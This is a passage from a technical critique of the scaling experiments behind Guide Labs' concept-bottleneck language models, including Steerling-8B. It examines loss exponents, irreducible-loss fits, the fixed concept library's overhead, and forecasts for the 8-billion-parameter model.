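| Residual kept or removed | Clearly higher loss when removed; HellaSwag about 0.31 instead of 0.36 | Share is 1.0 by construction when removed |
| Unknown embeddings in a full table or at rank 256 | No clear difference | Share about 0.90 with the full table, 0.80 at rank 256 |
| Three or five unknown concepts per known one | No gain from five | No difference |
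| Known teacher forcing falls to 0.5 or to 0 | No difference | Name match about 3.7 at 0.5, 2.6 at 0 |
| Unknown teacher forcing falls to 0.5 or to 0 | Slightly better at 0.5 | Share slightly higher at 0 |
| Diffusion blocks of 64 or 32 tokens | Lower loss with 64 | No difference |
| Masking rate rises during training or is uniform | Nearly equal; slightly lower loss when it rises | No lasting difference |

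Apart from the share that is 1.0 by construction, the two largest effects on the concept measures came with no visible change in text prediction. We would expect this from the identity. If the hidden state reaches the output layer regardless of the concepts, the concepts can become much less meaningful without making the predictions worse.

Removing the residual breaks the identity, and it hurt the model more than any other change tested. The HellaSwag score fell from 0.36 to 0.31. Random guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost almost half of its gain over chance. Madsen and colleagues show the gap in loss only as a pair of curves, which separate at the start of training and stay apart. They kept the residual because the gap was large and they did not know how it would compound at larger scale.

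This experiment probably overstates how much a true bottleneck must raise the loss. The model without a residual still used unknown embeddings of rank 256, so û could vary in only 256 of the backbone's 2,304 dimensions. The 16 known concepts active at each token had to supply the rest. The default settings also detach the unknown head from the backbone during training, so prediction errors could apparently reach the backbone only through the known concepts, or when teacher forcing supplied the target. With a residual, the errors reach the backbone directly. A fairer trial would have removed the residual and used a full table of unknown embeddings, but none of the tests did both.

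Two earlier results from the company suggest a smaller penalty. Ismail and colleagues' 2025 design has no residual and sends only k̂ + û to the output layer, but they report that its benchmark curves almost overlap with those of ordinary models. This is hard to reconcile with the later experiment unless the unknown embeddings or the training differed in some important way.

Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the residual from the finished 8-billion-parameter model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But the residual was available throughout training. Multiple-choice benchmarks are also a coarse test, since a model can still rank the right answer first when its probabilities have become worse.

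The scaling experiments use the version with the residual, so a constant penalty there would be evidence only about models trained to describe their hidden state in terms of concepts while leaving it free to contain anything else. For models whose predictions must pass through the concepts, the technical report makes a comparison at only one size, which can't distinguish a constant offset from a growing penalty.

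## What did the matched scaling experiments find?

In Guide Labs' experiments, models with a concept module have a higher loss than ordinary models at small compute budgets, but their loss falls faster as compute grows. If the fitted slopes are right, the gap shrinks with scale, which is better for interpretability than the constant offset the company claims. But the slopes come from a narrow range of compute budgets, and some of the other fitted numbers are hard to believe.

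### Four families of models

Madsen and colleagues used two backbones, an ordinary autoregressive transformer and a causal-diffusion model. The causal-diffusion model fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and each token can draw only on its own block and earlier ones. The researchers trained both backbones with and without the concept module, which gives four families, and used backbone sizes from about 9 million to 5.7 billion parameters.

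Each family has four IsoFLOP slices, and each slice has four to six model sizes.

| Families | Slice 1 (FLOPs) | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without concepts | 6 × 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 10²⁰ |
| With concepts | 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.1 × 10²⁰ | 3.09 × 10²⁰ |

The concept families start at a higher compute budget because the module is larger than the backbone in the smallest models, which made estimates of the best model size unreliable. The budgets include the module's operations, so a concept model has less compute left for its backbone and training tokens.

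All the runs used the same filtered web text, batch size and peak learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. The rate stayed at its peak for most of a run and fell to zero over the last fifth. This final phase lowers the loss, so the team ran it separately for every checkpoint. They had tried estimating its effect with a method that takes less compute, but the results were inconsistent across model families and sizes.

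Using the same learning rate for both kinds of model keeps the comparison simple, but the best rate for an ordinary model may not be best for one with dropout on its residual and three additional losses. Some of the measured gap could therefore come from a poorly suited learning rate.

For each slice, the analysis fits a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size to find the best size and the lowest loss. It then fits straight lines, on logarithmic axes, through the four best sizes and the four lowest losses to get the size exponent and the loss exponent. Finally, it fits Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with a floor to all the runs in a family together to get the irreducible loss and the token exponent. The token exponent describes how quickly the best number of training tokens grows with compute.

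### Steeper slopes with concepts

The table gives the estimates from the August 2026 version of the technical report, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The interval for the last size exponent comes from the June version by Madsen and colleagues.

| Family | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (nats) | Size exponent | Token exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 0.445 (0.409 to 0.559) |
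| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 0.524 (0.412 to 0.632) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 0.481 (0.370 to 0.643) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) | 0.503 (0.442 to 0.598) | 0.374 (0.204 to 0.548) |

The baselines' size exponents seem consistent with earlier studies, which found exponents of 0.46 to 0.52 for autoregressive models and 0.51 to 0.63 for masked diffusion models.

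Loss falls faster as compute grows in both families when the models have the concept module. Ten times the compute lowers the autoregressive models' loss by 13 percent without the module and 15 percent with it, and the diffusion models' loss by 11 percent without it and 15 percent with it. The intervals for the loss exponents don't overlap in either pair, so by the report's measure of uncertainty, the scaling lines with and without the module have different slopes.

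### From a "fixed tax" to a "fixed offset"

In December 2025, before running these experiments, Guide Labs claimed that interpretability behaves like a "fixed tax" (Ismail et al.). The team had trained three sizes of each model family, with and without concepts, and fitted straight lines to loss and to benchmark error against compute. They called the lines "essentially parallel" and described the difference as a modest constant penalty. They had no IsoFLOP slices, so they could not tell whether each model was the best size for its compute budget. They were also testing the earlier module, which had no residual.

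Madsen and colleagues kept the conclusion but stated it in two ways. They write in one passage that the module shifts the scaling exponents by a "small, fixed per-backbone offset", and in another that it adds at most a fixed offset to the validation loss. They summarise the result as an offset, "not a scaling tax".

A fixed shift in the exponents is different from a fixed offset in loss. If the concept module had added 0.3 nats at every budget, for example, the autoregressive loss exponent would have moved from −0.060 to about −0.054, but it moved to −0.070. These fits also can't show that the shift in the exponent is fixed, because each family has only one loss exponent.

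The data do fit a weaker version of the claim. The concept family does not fall further behind in either pair as compute grows, at least over the budgets tested.

Madsen and colleagues describe that range as three orders of magnitude, but the slices run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, a factor of about 52. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which has no ordinary counterpart. The two kinds of model overlap only between 10¹⁹ and about 10²⁰ FLOPs, or one order of magnitude. Two budgets match exactly and a third nearly matches.

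### How large is the gap?

Madsen and colleagues plot the lowest loss in each slice but don't list the values, so the gaps in nats can only be estimated. They report that the fitted line for diffusion models with concepts reaches about 2.25 nats at 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Extending that line back at its slope of −0.072 gives about 4.3 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 3.6 nats at 10²⁰. On the plot, the diffusion baseline appears to lie between 3.25 and 3.45 nats at 10²⁰. The estimate of the autoregressive gap is much rougher because both values have to be read from the plot.

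| Backbone | Estimated gap at 10¹⁹ FLOPs (nats) | Estimated gap at 10²⁰ | Extra compute needed at 10¹⁹ | Extra compute needed at 10²⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.6 | 4 times or more | 3 times or more |
| Diffusion | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 4 to 9 times | 2 to 5 times |

The last two columns use the fitted lines to estimate the factor by which a concept model's compute would have to increase to match the baseline. Even the low end of these ranges is hard to call small. At a gap of 0.2 nats, the concept model typically gives the true token 18 percent less probability than the baseline does.

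The trend is more certain than the level, because it depends only on the loss exponents. If k is the extra compute a concept model needs, equal loss on the two autoregressive lines requires

k ∝ C^(−0.010/0.070)

where 0.010 is the difference between the exponents. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore divides k by about 1.4. For diffusion models it divides k by about 1.8.

Of the four patterns described earlier, only an overhead that shrinks as models grow makes k fall. Madsen and colleagues likewise attribute the steeper slopes to the concept library, whose overhead is greatest in the smallest models.

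### Where the lines would cross

If a concept family starts behind and improves faster, the fitted lines must cross somewhere. Suppose its loss is r times the baseline's at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and its loss exponent is steeper by Δ. The lines then cross at

C = 10²⁰ × r^(1/Δ)

For the diffusion pair, the estimated gap puts the loss ratio r between 1.05 and 1.12, and Δ is 0.019. The crossing would then come between about 1.5 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²² FLOPs, which is less than Steerling-8B's training compute. For the autoregressive pair, r is at least about 1.08 and Δ is 0.010, so the crossing would come no earlier than about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs. Each additional percentage point in r would multiply the compute at that crossing by 2.7.

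Beyond the point where the two extrapolated lines cross, a model with the concept module would predict text better than an ordinary model trained with the same compute. This seems unlikely, since the module does not let the model express anything an ordinary transformer could not. The concept labels might help with training, because the language model that produced the original tags was trained on other text. But Madsen and colleagues do not claim this benefit, and the extrapolated crossing would be weak evidence for it.

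Small errors in the slopes also move the crossing a long way. With the smallest plausible autoregressive gap, it falls anywhere from about 3 × 10²² to 8 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, depending on which opposite ends of the reported intervals are used. Both straight lines eventually predict losses below any floor. At Steerling-8B's compute budget, the line for diffusion models with concepts already predicted a loss 0.47 nats too low.

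### A lower floor for the constrained model

The fits that include an irreducible loss term have a similar problem. With concepts, the estimated irreducible loss falls from 1.857 to 1.193 nats for autoregressive models and from 2.658 to 1.942 nats for diffusion models. If these estimates were literally true, a concept model at unlimited scale would typically give the true token about twice as much probability as an ordinary model at unlimited scale.

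Both model families learn from the same text, so a concept module might leave the loss floor unchanged, or raise it if the extra training objectives keep interfering. The module has no obvious way to lower the floor by two-thirds of a nat.

A more likely explanation is that the experiments hardly constrain the floor. The baseline slices cover a factor of 17 in compute and the concept slices a factor of 31, so the bend that a floor produces is hard to see. If something raises the losses of the smallest concept models, the curve descends more steeply over this short range, and the fit places the floor lower. Madsen and colleagues write that the irreducible-loss term absorbs this curvature. If so, the term no longer estimates the entropy of text.

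The intervals also suggest that the data contain little information about the floor. For diffusion models with concepts, the interval runs from 0.14 to 2.47 nats. A model with a loss of 0.14 nats would typically give the correct token a probability of 87 percent at each hidden position, even with half the passage masked on average. In the June version, Madsen and colleagues gave the same central estimate with a narrower interval of 1.00 to 2.10 nats.

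Madsen and colleagues defend comparisons within each pair on the grounds that both members use the same loss calculation. This removes one source of bias, but it doesn't help if the data are too sparse to locate the floor. A more informative analysis would fit both members of a pair with a shared floor and compare their coefficients and exponents.

### Do concept models need to be larger?

The size exponent matters because it determines which models count as compute-optimal. Madsen and colleagues call the changes in it small. With concepts, it rises by 0.093 for autoregressive models and falls by 0.129 for diffusion models. If the concept module had one general effect on the best use of compute, we would expect the exponent to move in the same direction for both.

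The joint fit reverses the direction of the change in the size exponent for both model types. If compute is proportional to model size times tokens, the size and token exponents should sum to 1. The token exponents in the table then imply that the size exponent falls from 0.555 to 0.476 for autoregressive models and rises from 0.519 to 0.626 for diffusion models. This proportionality is only approximate for the concept families, because the module's share of the compute depends on model size, but the formula behind the reported token exponents relies on the same approximation.

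The size exponent for diffusion models with concepts is also reported inconsistently. An appendix on the final training phase gives it as 0.686 in the text but 0.503 in the accompanying table. According to the text, the final phase raised the exponent from 0.574 to 0.686. If 0.503 is correct, the final phase lowered the exponent, and the appendix's explanation of why larger models gained more is backwards. If 0.686 is correct, the concept module raised the size exponent on both backbones, instead of raising it on one and lowering it on the other.

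If compute increases a thousandfold, the best model becomes 32 times larger with an exponent of 0.503 and 114 times larger with an exponent of 0.686.

These problems affect the loss exponent less, because the loss curve in each slice is fairly flat near its minimum. Choosing a slightly wrong model size therefore changes the lowest loss very little.

### The diffusion slope depends on how one measures loss

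The estimated loss of a diffusion model depends on how much of the text researchers mask. Madsen and colleagues recalculated the loss of their diffusion baselines in four ways. One masks half the tokens every time. Two average over a range of masking rates, either nine fixed rates or random ones. The last draws a separate random rate for each block.

| Method | Loss exponent | Irreducible loss (nats) | Size exponent |
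|---|---|---|---|
| Half the tokens masked | −0.071 | 1.914 | 0.612 |
| Nine fixed rates | −0.054 | 2.416 | 0.611 |
| One random rate per batch (used for the main results) | −0.053 | 2.658 | 0.632 |
| One random rate per block | −0.039 | 3.353 | 0.615 |

The size exponent hardly changes. The loss exponent varies by 0.032, more than the 0.019 difference between the diffusion families with and without concepts, although the appendix describes it as robust. When half the tokens are masked, the family without concepts has an exponent of −0.071, almost the same as the concept family's −0.072 under the main method.

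The masking rate explains much of this. The loss exponent is −0.120 at a masking rate of 10 percent, because the model has plenty of context and can learn to use it better. It is only −0.013 at 90 percent, because even a large model can infer little from so few visible tokens.

The main comparison uses the same method for both diffusion families, so these differences don't invalidate it. But the appendix applies the four methods only to the baselines. If the concept module helps or harms prediction more at some masking rates than at others, the difference in slopes could change with the method. The autoregressive comparison avoids this problem because its loss is exact, so its smaller slope difference of 0.010 is better evidence that the concept family's loss falls faster.

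### How much can one trust fits like these?

Researchers have found errors in scaling fits based on far more data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), by Besiroglu and colleagues, refitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to 240 of the original data points. The coefficient of the data term, one of five numbers in the formula, was about 2,085 instead of 411. Even with 240 points, its standard error was about 1,293, more than half the estimate.

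*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the data from the published plot and again found a size exponent of about 0.50, so the main conclusion about model size held. But the interval around the exponent was about 0.045 wide, more than forty times the reported width. The narrow interval reappeared when each refit to resampled data started from the original solution instead of searching from scratch.

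Madsen and colleagues' interval for the autoregressive size exponent is 0.048 wide, about the same as in that reanalysis, although their slices contain only 16 to 24 combinations of model size and budget. The two analyses use different methods, so the widths needn't match, but the newer interval may be too narrow because of how it was calculated. The team repeatedly shuffled the differences between the observed losses and the fitted parabolas, then refitted. A parabola has three adjustable parameters, so if a slice has only four points, the curve passes close to all of them however noisy they are, and the remaining differences are on average only about half as large as the true errors. Six points would reduce the problem but not remove it. The intervals for the loss exponents were calculated the same way, so their lack of overlap in the results table is less decisive than it looks.

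Fitting parabolas also introduces errors that more careful measurement would not remove. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to noise-free artificial data. The method recovered the right answer when loss depended equally strongly on model size and data. With the published Chinchilla exponents, it misjudged the best number of tokens by up to about 4 percent, because the true loss curve isn't a parabola. The fitted exponents were still correct in that test because the error was the same at every compute budget.

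Real experiments can be less accurate if the sampled model sizes are not centred on the best one. Using Meta's published data for Llama 3, Czech and colleagues found that the method overestimated the best number of tokens for the largest model by about 60 percent compared with a joint fit. Guide Labs chose from nine backbones, most roughly twice the size of the one before, so its slices are almost certainly not all centred in the same way.

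Czech and colleagues recommend the joint fit because it largely avoids these biases, but it also produced the implausible floors for the concept models. Madsen and colleagues minimise the same measure of error as Hoffmann and colleagues, starting from a grid of initial guesses. On the four datasets that Mlodozeniec and Frei examined, this standard procedure left the error between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum, and on one of them a coarser grid did better than a finer one. Some of the difference between the estimated floors could therefore come from the search procedure as well as from uncertainty in the data.

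## Why does a fixed concept library make small models look worse?

Guide Labs used the same 33,732 labels for every concept model in its scaling experiments, whether the backbone had 9 million parameters or 5.7 billion. Madsen and colleagues think this is why loss falls faster with compute when the concept module is present. The library makes up most of a small model and raises its loss, but it is only a small part of a large one. A line fitted through both is therefore steeper than it would be if the library grew with the backbone. They call this the fixed-library bias and warn that much larger concept models would probably improve more slowly than the fitted lines predict.

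If they are right, the gap between the two kinds of model shrinks over the range they tested. Madsen and colleagues contradicted this in the company's June announcement, where they described the lines as parallel, with a "small constant gap".

### How much of the model is library?

Let d be the width of the hidden state, n the number of known concepts, m the number of unknown concepts and R the rank of the unknown embeddings. The known head has one matrix that scores the concepts and another that holds their embeddings, with dn numbers each. The unknown head compresses the hidden state to R numbers and scores m concepts from those, which takes dR + Rm parameters. Its factorised embeddings take the same number again. In total:

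module parameters = 2dn + 2R(m + d)

With n = 33,732, m = 101,196 and R = 256, a model of width 320 has 21.6 million parameters in the known head and 52.0 million in the unknown head. Its backbone has 9.2 million, so the module makes up 89 percent of the 82.8 million total. The formula also reproduces the totals that Madsen and colleagues list for the other eight sizes.

A backbone with L layers of width d has roughly 15Ld² parameters. Doubling both width and depth makes the backbone eight times larger but the module less than twice as large. From the smallest model in the experiments to the largest, the backbone grows about 620-fold and the module 4.3-fold.

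Comparisons at equal compute depend on operations as well as parameters. For each training token, Madsen and colleagues count

backbone: 6P + 12Ld × 4,096

module: 6(2dn + 2dR + Rm)

where P is the number of backbone parameters. The factor of 6 covers two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction and four when training adjusts it. The second backbone term is attention, which compares each token with others in a sequence of 4,096. The last two columns of the table apply these formulas.

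| Backbone parameters | Width | Total with module | Module's share of parameters | Module's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2M | 320 | 82.8M | 89% | 66% |
| 23.6M | 512 | 110.2M | 79% | 55% |
| 86.5M | 768 | 190.5M | 55% | 34% |
| 197.7M | 1,024 | 319.1M | 38% | 24% |
| 401.1M | 1,280 | 540.0M | 26% | 16% |
| 779.9M | 1,792 | 953.6M | 18% | 13% |
| 1,510M | 2,304 | 1,718M | 12% | 9% |
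| 3,228M | 3,072 | 3,489M | 7% | 6% |
| 5,694M | 3,840 | 6,007M | 5% | 4% |

The share of compute is lower partly because attention uses many operations but few parameters. Attention accounts for 63 percent of the operations in the smallest backbone.

The compute formula also counts only one of the unknown head's two large matrices. This is reasonable when the model uses just its 128 strongest unknown concepts, but in the listed settings that limit applies only in the final training phase. Counting both matrices throughout would raise the module's share of compute from 66 to 75 percent in the smallest model and hardly change it in the largest.

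### What the library costs a small model

The module's operations leave less compute for training the backbone. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, a model with 198 million backbone parameters can train on 5.4 billion tokens without the module and 4.1 billion with it. At 5.7 billion parameters, the module reduces the number of tokens by only 4 percent.

A small model may also get little use out of its concept library. At a width of 320, there are 105 known concepts for every dimension of the hidden state, so their embeddings have to overlap heavily. At a width of 3,840, there are about nine per dimension.

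Small training runs also contain fewer examples of each concept. The web text in these experiments averages about 107 tokens per chunk, so the 4.1 billion tokens above make up about 38 million chunks. In the sample Guide Labs used to check its labels, each chunk had about four concepts. At that rate, the average concept would appear in about 4,700 chunks, and rare concepts in far fewer. The module's design suggests that a known head that has seen too few examples makes poor predictions, which leaves more of the hidden state in the residual, where dropout adds noise. Madsen and colleagues don't give this explanation; they say only that the smallest models have too many library parameters and under-use them.

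Both effects raise the loss most at low compute, which makes the fitted line steeper and can hide a real scaling penalty. Suppose an ordinary family has a loss exponent of −0.060 and the concept objectives worsen it to −0.057. If the shrinking overhead changes the fitted exponent by −0.003 over the tested range, the two lines look parallel, even though the concept family will scale worse once the overhead is negligible. If the concept objectives don't change the exponent, the same overhead makes the module appear to improve scaling.

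The company's earlier evidence for parallel lines has a related problem. Ismail and colleagues calculated compute as 6ND, where N is the number of non-embedding parameters. If N left out the module, their plots understated the small concept models' compute, which would hide part of the gap where it was largest.

### How much of the gap comes from extra operations?

If the module used compute but had no effect on what the backbone learns, a concept model would match an ordinary model with the same backbone and training tokens. Its only disadvantage would be the compute spent on the module.

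The table uses the corrected Chinchilla formula of Besiroglu and colleagues to estimate roughly how this would affect the loss of the autoregressive backbones, with and without the module's operations. The last column repeats the rough estimates of the actual gap from the scaling experiments.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Best backbone without module | Best backbone with module | Gap from operations alone (nats) | Estimated actual gap (nats) |
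|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 250M | 280M | 0.06 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| 10²⁰ | 860M | 890M | 0.02 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 3.09 × 10²⁰ | 1.5B | 1.6B | 0.01 | no ordinary model |

The operations would explain 7 to 19 percent of the gap at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 3 to 10 percent at 10²⁰.

Diffusion models seem to need more training tokens per parameter, so their best backbones are smaller and the module is larger relative to them. At 80 tokens per parameter, the baseline's fitted slope implies a gap of about 0.07 nats at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 0.03 at 10²⁰. The implied gap is again less than a fifth of the estimated one.

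Most of the gap must therefore have another cause. It could be the under-used library, the added training objectives, the dropout on the residual, or a learning rate that suits ordinary models better. Of these, only the effect of the under-used library has to shrink as the backbone grows.

The extra operations explain even less of the difference in slopes. If both autoregressive families covered the concept models' compute range, the operations would steepen the calculated loss exponent from −0.061 to −0.065. But the ordinary models covered a lower range, where a loss curve with a floor is steeper on logarithmic axes, and their calculated exponent there is −0.068. With the compute budgets Guide Labs used, the extra operations alone would therefore give the concept family a slightly shallower slope than the baseline, but its reported slope was steeper by 0.010. The calculation is approximate,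 since the formula comes from different data and the reported baseline exponent is −0.060. Still, if the fixed library caused the steeper slope, it must have raised the loss of small models by much more than its operations can explain.

The best model sizes don't fit the explanation well either. The module's operations take up a larger share of the compute when the backbone is small, so they should raise the best backbone size at low compute budgets and barely change it at high ones. In the calculation, this lowers the size exponent by about 0.02, but the reported exponent for autoregressive models rose by 0.093. Madsen and colleagues define size as the number of non-embedding parameters, which leaves unclear whether they counted the module for the concept families, but counting it should have lowered the exponent further.

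### The same problem with vocabularies

Ordinary language models also contain a fixed-length list, the vocabulary. Each token has an input vector and an output vector, though some models use the same vector for both. Like the concept library, the tables of these vectors grow with the model's width but not its depth.

They help explain why Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. Their size exponent was 0.73, compared with about 0.5 in the Chinchilla work, and they left the embeddings out of their parameter counts. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* describes total size as

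N_total = N + ωN^(1/3)

where N leaves out the embeddings and ω is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and the shape of the model. The cube root appears because width grows as the cube root of N when depth and width grow together. If the total grows as the square root of compute and the embeddings grow more slowly than the total, the rest must grow faster. The paper tested this by simulating 20 models with 790 to 1.58 billion non-embedding parameters, using losses from the Chinchilla formula. A fit to the non-embedding counts gave an exponent close to 0.73, although the simulated losses came from a formula whose exponent is about 0.5.

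Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the earlier result by training models on two datasets. They traced its disagreement with the Chinchilla law to failing to count the output layer's compute, a warmup period (when the learning rate rises to its peak) that was too long for small models, and optimiser settings that were not adjusted for model size. After they corrected these, their results closely matched the Chinchilla law. They also found that careful decay of the learning rate was not essential, contrary to what Hoffmann and colleagues had suggested.

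Guide Labs shortened the warmup for its smaller runs but repeated two of the other choices. It used the same peak learning rate and batch size for every model, and it left the output layer out of its compute formula for all four families. Because the vocabulary has 100,281 tokens, the smallest model's output layer uses more operations than its entire backbone. Counting the output layer would lower the concept module's share of compute from 66 to 46 percent at that size and from 24 to 19 percent for the 198-million-parameter backbone. The omission doesn't fully cancel out in comparisons between ordinary models and models with a concept module, because the output layer adds proportionally more compute to the ordinary ones.

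Larger models may do better with larger vocabularies. *Scaling Laws with Vocabulary* (2024) reports experiments with models of 33 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 500 billion characters. The best vocabulary size increased with compute under all three estimation methods. For Llama2-70B, the estimate was at least 216,000 tokens, about seven times the 32,000 it has. *ScaMo* (2024) found something similar for models that generate human movement from a codebook of motion fragments. Small models did worse as the codebook grew, while large ones did better up to a point.

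Concept libraries are only partly comparable to token vocabularies. A larger vocabulary lets each token cover more text, which can directly improve prediction for a given amount of compute. Adding concept labels doesn't shorten the text, so the loss may be lowest with no library at all.

*Skaling* (2026) shows that getting the counts right doesn't settle which formula to fit. It compares the Chinchilla form with an alternative on Farseer, a published set of training runs. When fitted to all the training points, the two had similar errors on the most distant extrapolations, at 2.5 and 2.3. When fitted to only an L-shaped subset, the Chinchilla form's error was 9.8 and the alternative's was 1.6. A formula can fit the available data well and still extrapolate badly. The Chinchilla form also has no term for the extra bend that the fixed library gives the concept families.

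### How to separate the bias from a real effect

Guide Labs could measure the exact effect of the module's operations on the gap and the slope without training new models. It would add those operations to the compute counted for its ordinary models, as if they had carried a module that did nothing, and then refit the runs. The result would replace the rough estimate above. The team could also compare the families only at the budgets they share, which would remove the distortion from different compute ranges.

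Another simple test would be to leave out the smallest backbones. If an overhead that fades causes the steeper slope, the difference between the families should shrink. In the calculation above, the operations affect the slope about half as much between 10²⁰ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs as between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰. But each family has only four budgets, so removing one would leave very little data. New runs of ordinary models at 3 × 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with matching concept models, would be more informative.

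A more direct test would let the library grow with the backbone. In the model with 1.5 billion backbone parameters, the module adds 9.7 percent to the backbone's compute. To keep that percentage the same, with three unknown concepts for every known one, the smallest model would need about 1,600 known concepts, the 198-million-parameter model 10,300 and the largest 73,600. Atlas could supply the smaller libraries, because Guide Labs has already placed Atlas's concepts in a hierarchy of subjects with about 2,600 occupied categories. If the slopes of the two families then matched, the fixed library would likely explain why they differed before. But a library of 1,600 broad subjects is easier to learn than one of 33,732 narrow ones, so this test would change the difficulty of the task as well as the compute it requires.

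A dummy module with the same matrices, dropout and number of operations as the real one, but no concept labels, would avoid this problem. The dropout is needed because without it the three parts of the hidden state add up to the original, and the dummy would differ from an ordinary model only in the compute it uses. A third family of models could be trained with real labels shuffled between chunks, so that they have to predict just as many concepts but the labels are meaningless.

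If the dummy did as badly as the real module, human-readable concepts would not be the cause of the extra loss, and Guide Labs could try to reduce it through better engineering, such as less dropout. If the dummy matched the ordinary models after accounting for its operations, the cause would be the labels and the training built around them. Madsen and colleagues ran neither control, so their data can't show how much of the gap comes from interpretability and how much from a large extra layer.

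### Could the library become too small?

For very large models, the concept library may be too small. A backbone with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would have about 80 billion parameters, and the current module would make up less than 1 percent of the model. If the module used the same share of compute as it does in the largest model of the scaling experiments, it could hold about 220,000 known concepts.

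Guide Labs might not be able to find that many useful concepts. When the team sorted its tags into more groups, the groups became more coherent, but the improvement levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 groups. Beyond that, the procedure increasingly separated tags that belonged together. Of the 80,000 groups the team chose, about 17,000 failed the coherence checks, and merging near-duplicates removed almost half of the rest. A larger corpus or one with more specialised text might support a longer list, but rarer concepts would have fewer examples and probably less reliable labels.

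Large models might make distinctions that the library has no concepts for. The unknown concepts could cover some of them, but their rank is also fixed, so the unknown part can vary in 80 percent of the hidden state's dimensions at a width of 320 and only 6 percent at 4,096. Even so, a library that is too small doesn't necessarily raise the loss, because the residual can carry whatever the concepts miss.

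If the residual grew as a result, training with dropout on it would become noisier, and the loss penalty could start to rise again at model sizes well beyond those in the scaling experiments. There is no sign of this so far, as the share of the logits that comes from concepts rose with compute in both families. But an overhead that shrinks between 10¹⁹ and 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs is weak evidence that the same library would still be adequate at 10²⁵.

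## What does the 8-billion-parameter model add?

Steerling-8B tests the small-scale fits far beyond the compute range they were fitted on. Guide Labs trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens with 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 246 times the largest budget in the matched experiments. It is a causal-diffusion model with the concept module, so it extends only one of the four model families. The other three have no runs above about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs.

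### Forecasting the loss

Madsen and colleagues fitted two curves to the small diffusion models with concepts and extended both to Steerling-8B's compute. The straight line on logarithmic axes predicted about 2.25 nats of loss, and Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, which includes a floor on the loss, predicted 2.61. The measured loss was 2.72, so the forecasts were too low by 0.47 and 0.11 nats respectively.

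The straight line failed because loss fell much faster among the small models than afterwards. A slope of −0.072 would lower the loss by a third over a 246-fold increase in compute, from about 3.34 nats at the largest small-scale budget to 2.25, but the actual average slope was about −0.038. Some flattening would happen in any model family whose loss approaches a floor, and the fixed-library bias probably adds to it. The formula with a floor can bend, so it handles both effects better, although it can't separate them.

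How much compute is 0.11 nats worth? The fitted floor for this family is 1.94 nats, so the forecast left 0.67 nats of reducible loss and the real model has 0.78. The reported losses imply that the reducible loss shrinks with an exponent of about 0.14. The error in compute is then

(0.78 / 0.67)^(1/0.14) ≈ 3

According to the fitted curve, reaching Steerling-8B's loss of 2.72 nats should have taken about 2.6 × 10²² FLOPs, a third of the compute used to train it. Very little of this gap comes from the model's size. At 80 tokens per parameter, the best size for Steerling-8B's training compute would be about 13 billion parameters, but with exponents like Chinchilla's, using 8 billion instead raises the loss by only about 0.01 nats.

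The forecast also has a wide margin of error, which Madsen and colleagues don't report. Their interval for the floor runs from 0.14 to 2.47 nats. If the curve must pass through the losses on the fitted line at 10¹⁹ and 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the two ends of this interval give forecasts of 2.26 and 2.74 nats for Steerling-8B. The measured loss falls just inside this range, and the failed straight-line forecast falls just outside it. The central forecast was reasonably accurate, but there was little reason to expect that from the small models alone.

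### The missing ordinary model

The forecast shows that small concept models can roughly predict how a large one will perform. It can't show whether the gap between concept and ordinary models stays fixed, because Madsen and colleagues report no ordinary diffusion model at this scale. Even if the concept module tripled the compute needed at 10²⁰ FLOPs and multiplied it by ten at 10²², a curve fitted only to concept models could still predict the next one well. Ismail and colleagues describe the sizes of their earlier matched pairs only as small, medium and large, and mention no ordinary model with 8 billion parameters.

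Without an ordinary diffusion model trained with the same compute as Steerling-8B, the gap between the two can only be estimated from a forecast, and the forecast is too uncertain to limit it tightly. The fitted floor, the lowest loss an ordinary model could reach, is 2.658 nats. If that is correct, Steerling-8B is at most 0.06 nats worse. But the interval for the floor runs from 1.950 to 2.839 nats, and at the low end the gap could be as large as 0.77 nats.

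These limits assume an ordinary model that has already reached its floor. The table gives estimated losses for an ordinary diffusion model with Steerling-8B's compute. The estimates start from a loss of 3.35 nats at 10²⁰ FLOPs, the middle of the range readable from the published plot, and use the reported slope of −0.053 to set the curve's steepness over the tested budgets. An error of 0.1 nats in the starting value would change the results by up to 0.07 nats.

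| Assumed floor for ordinary models (nats) | Largest possible gap | Estimated loss of an ordinary model | Estimated gap to Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (straight line) | no useful limit | 2.36 | 0.36 |
| 1.950 | 0.77 | 2.60 | 0.12 |
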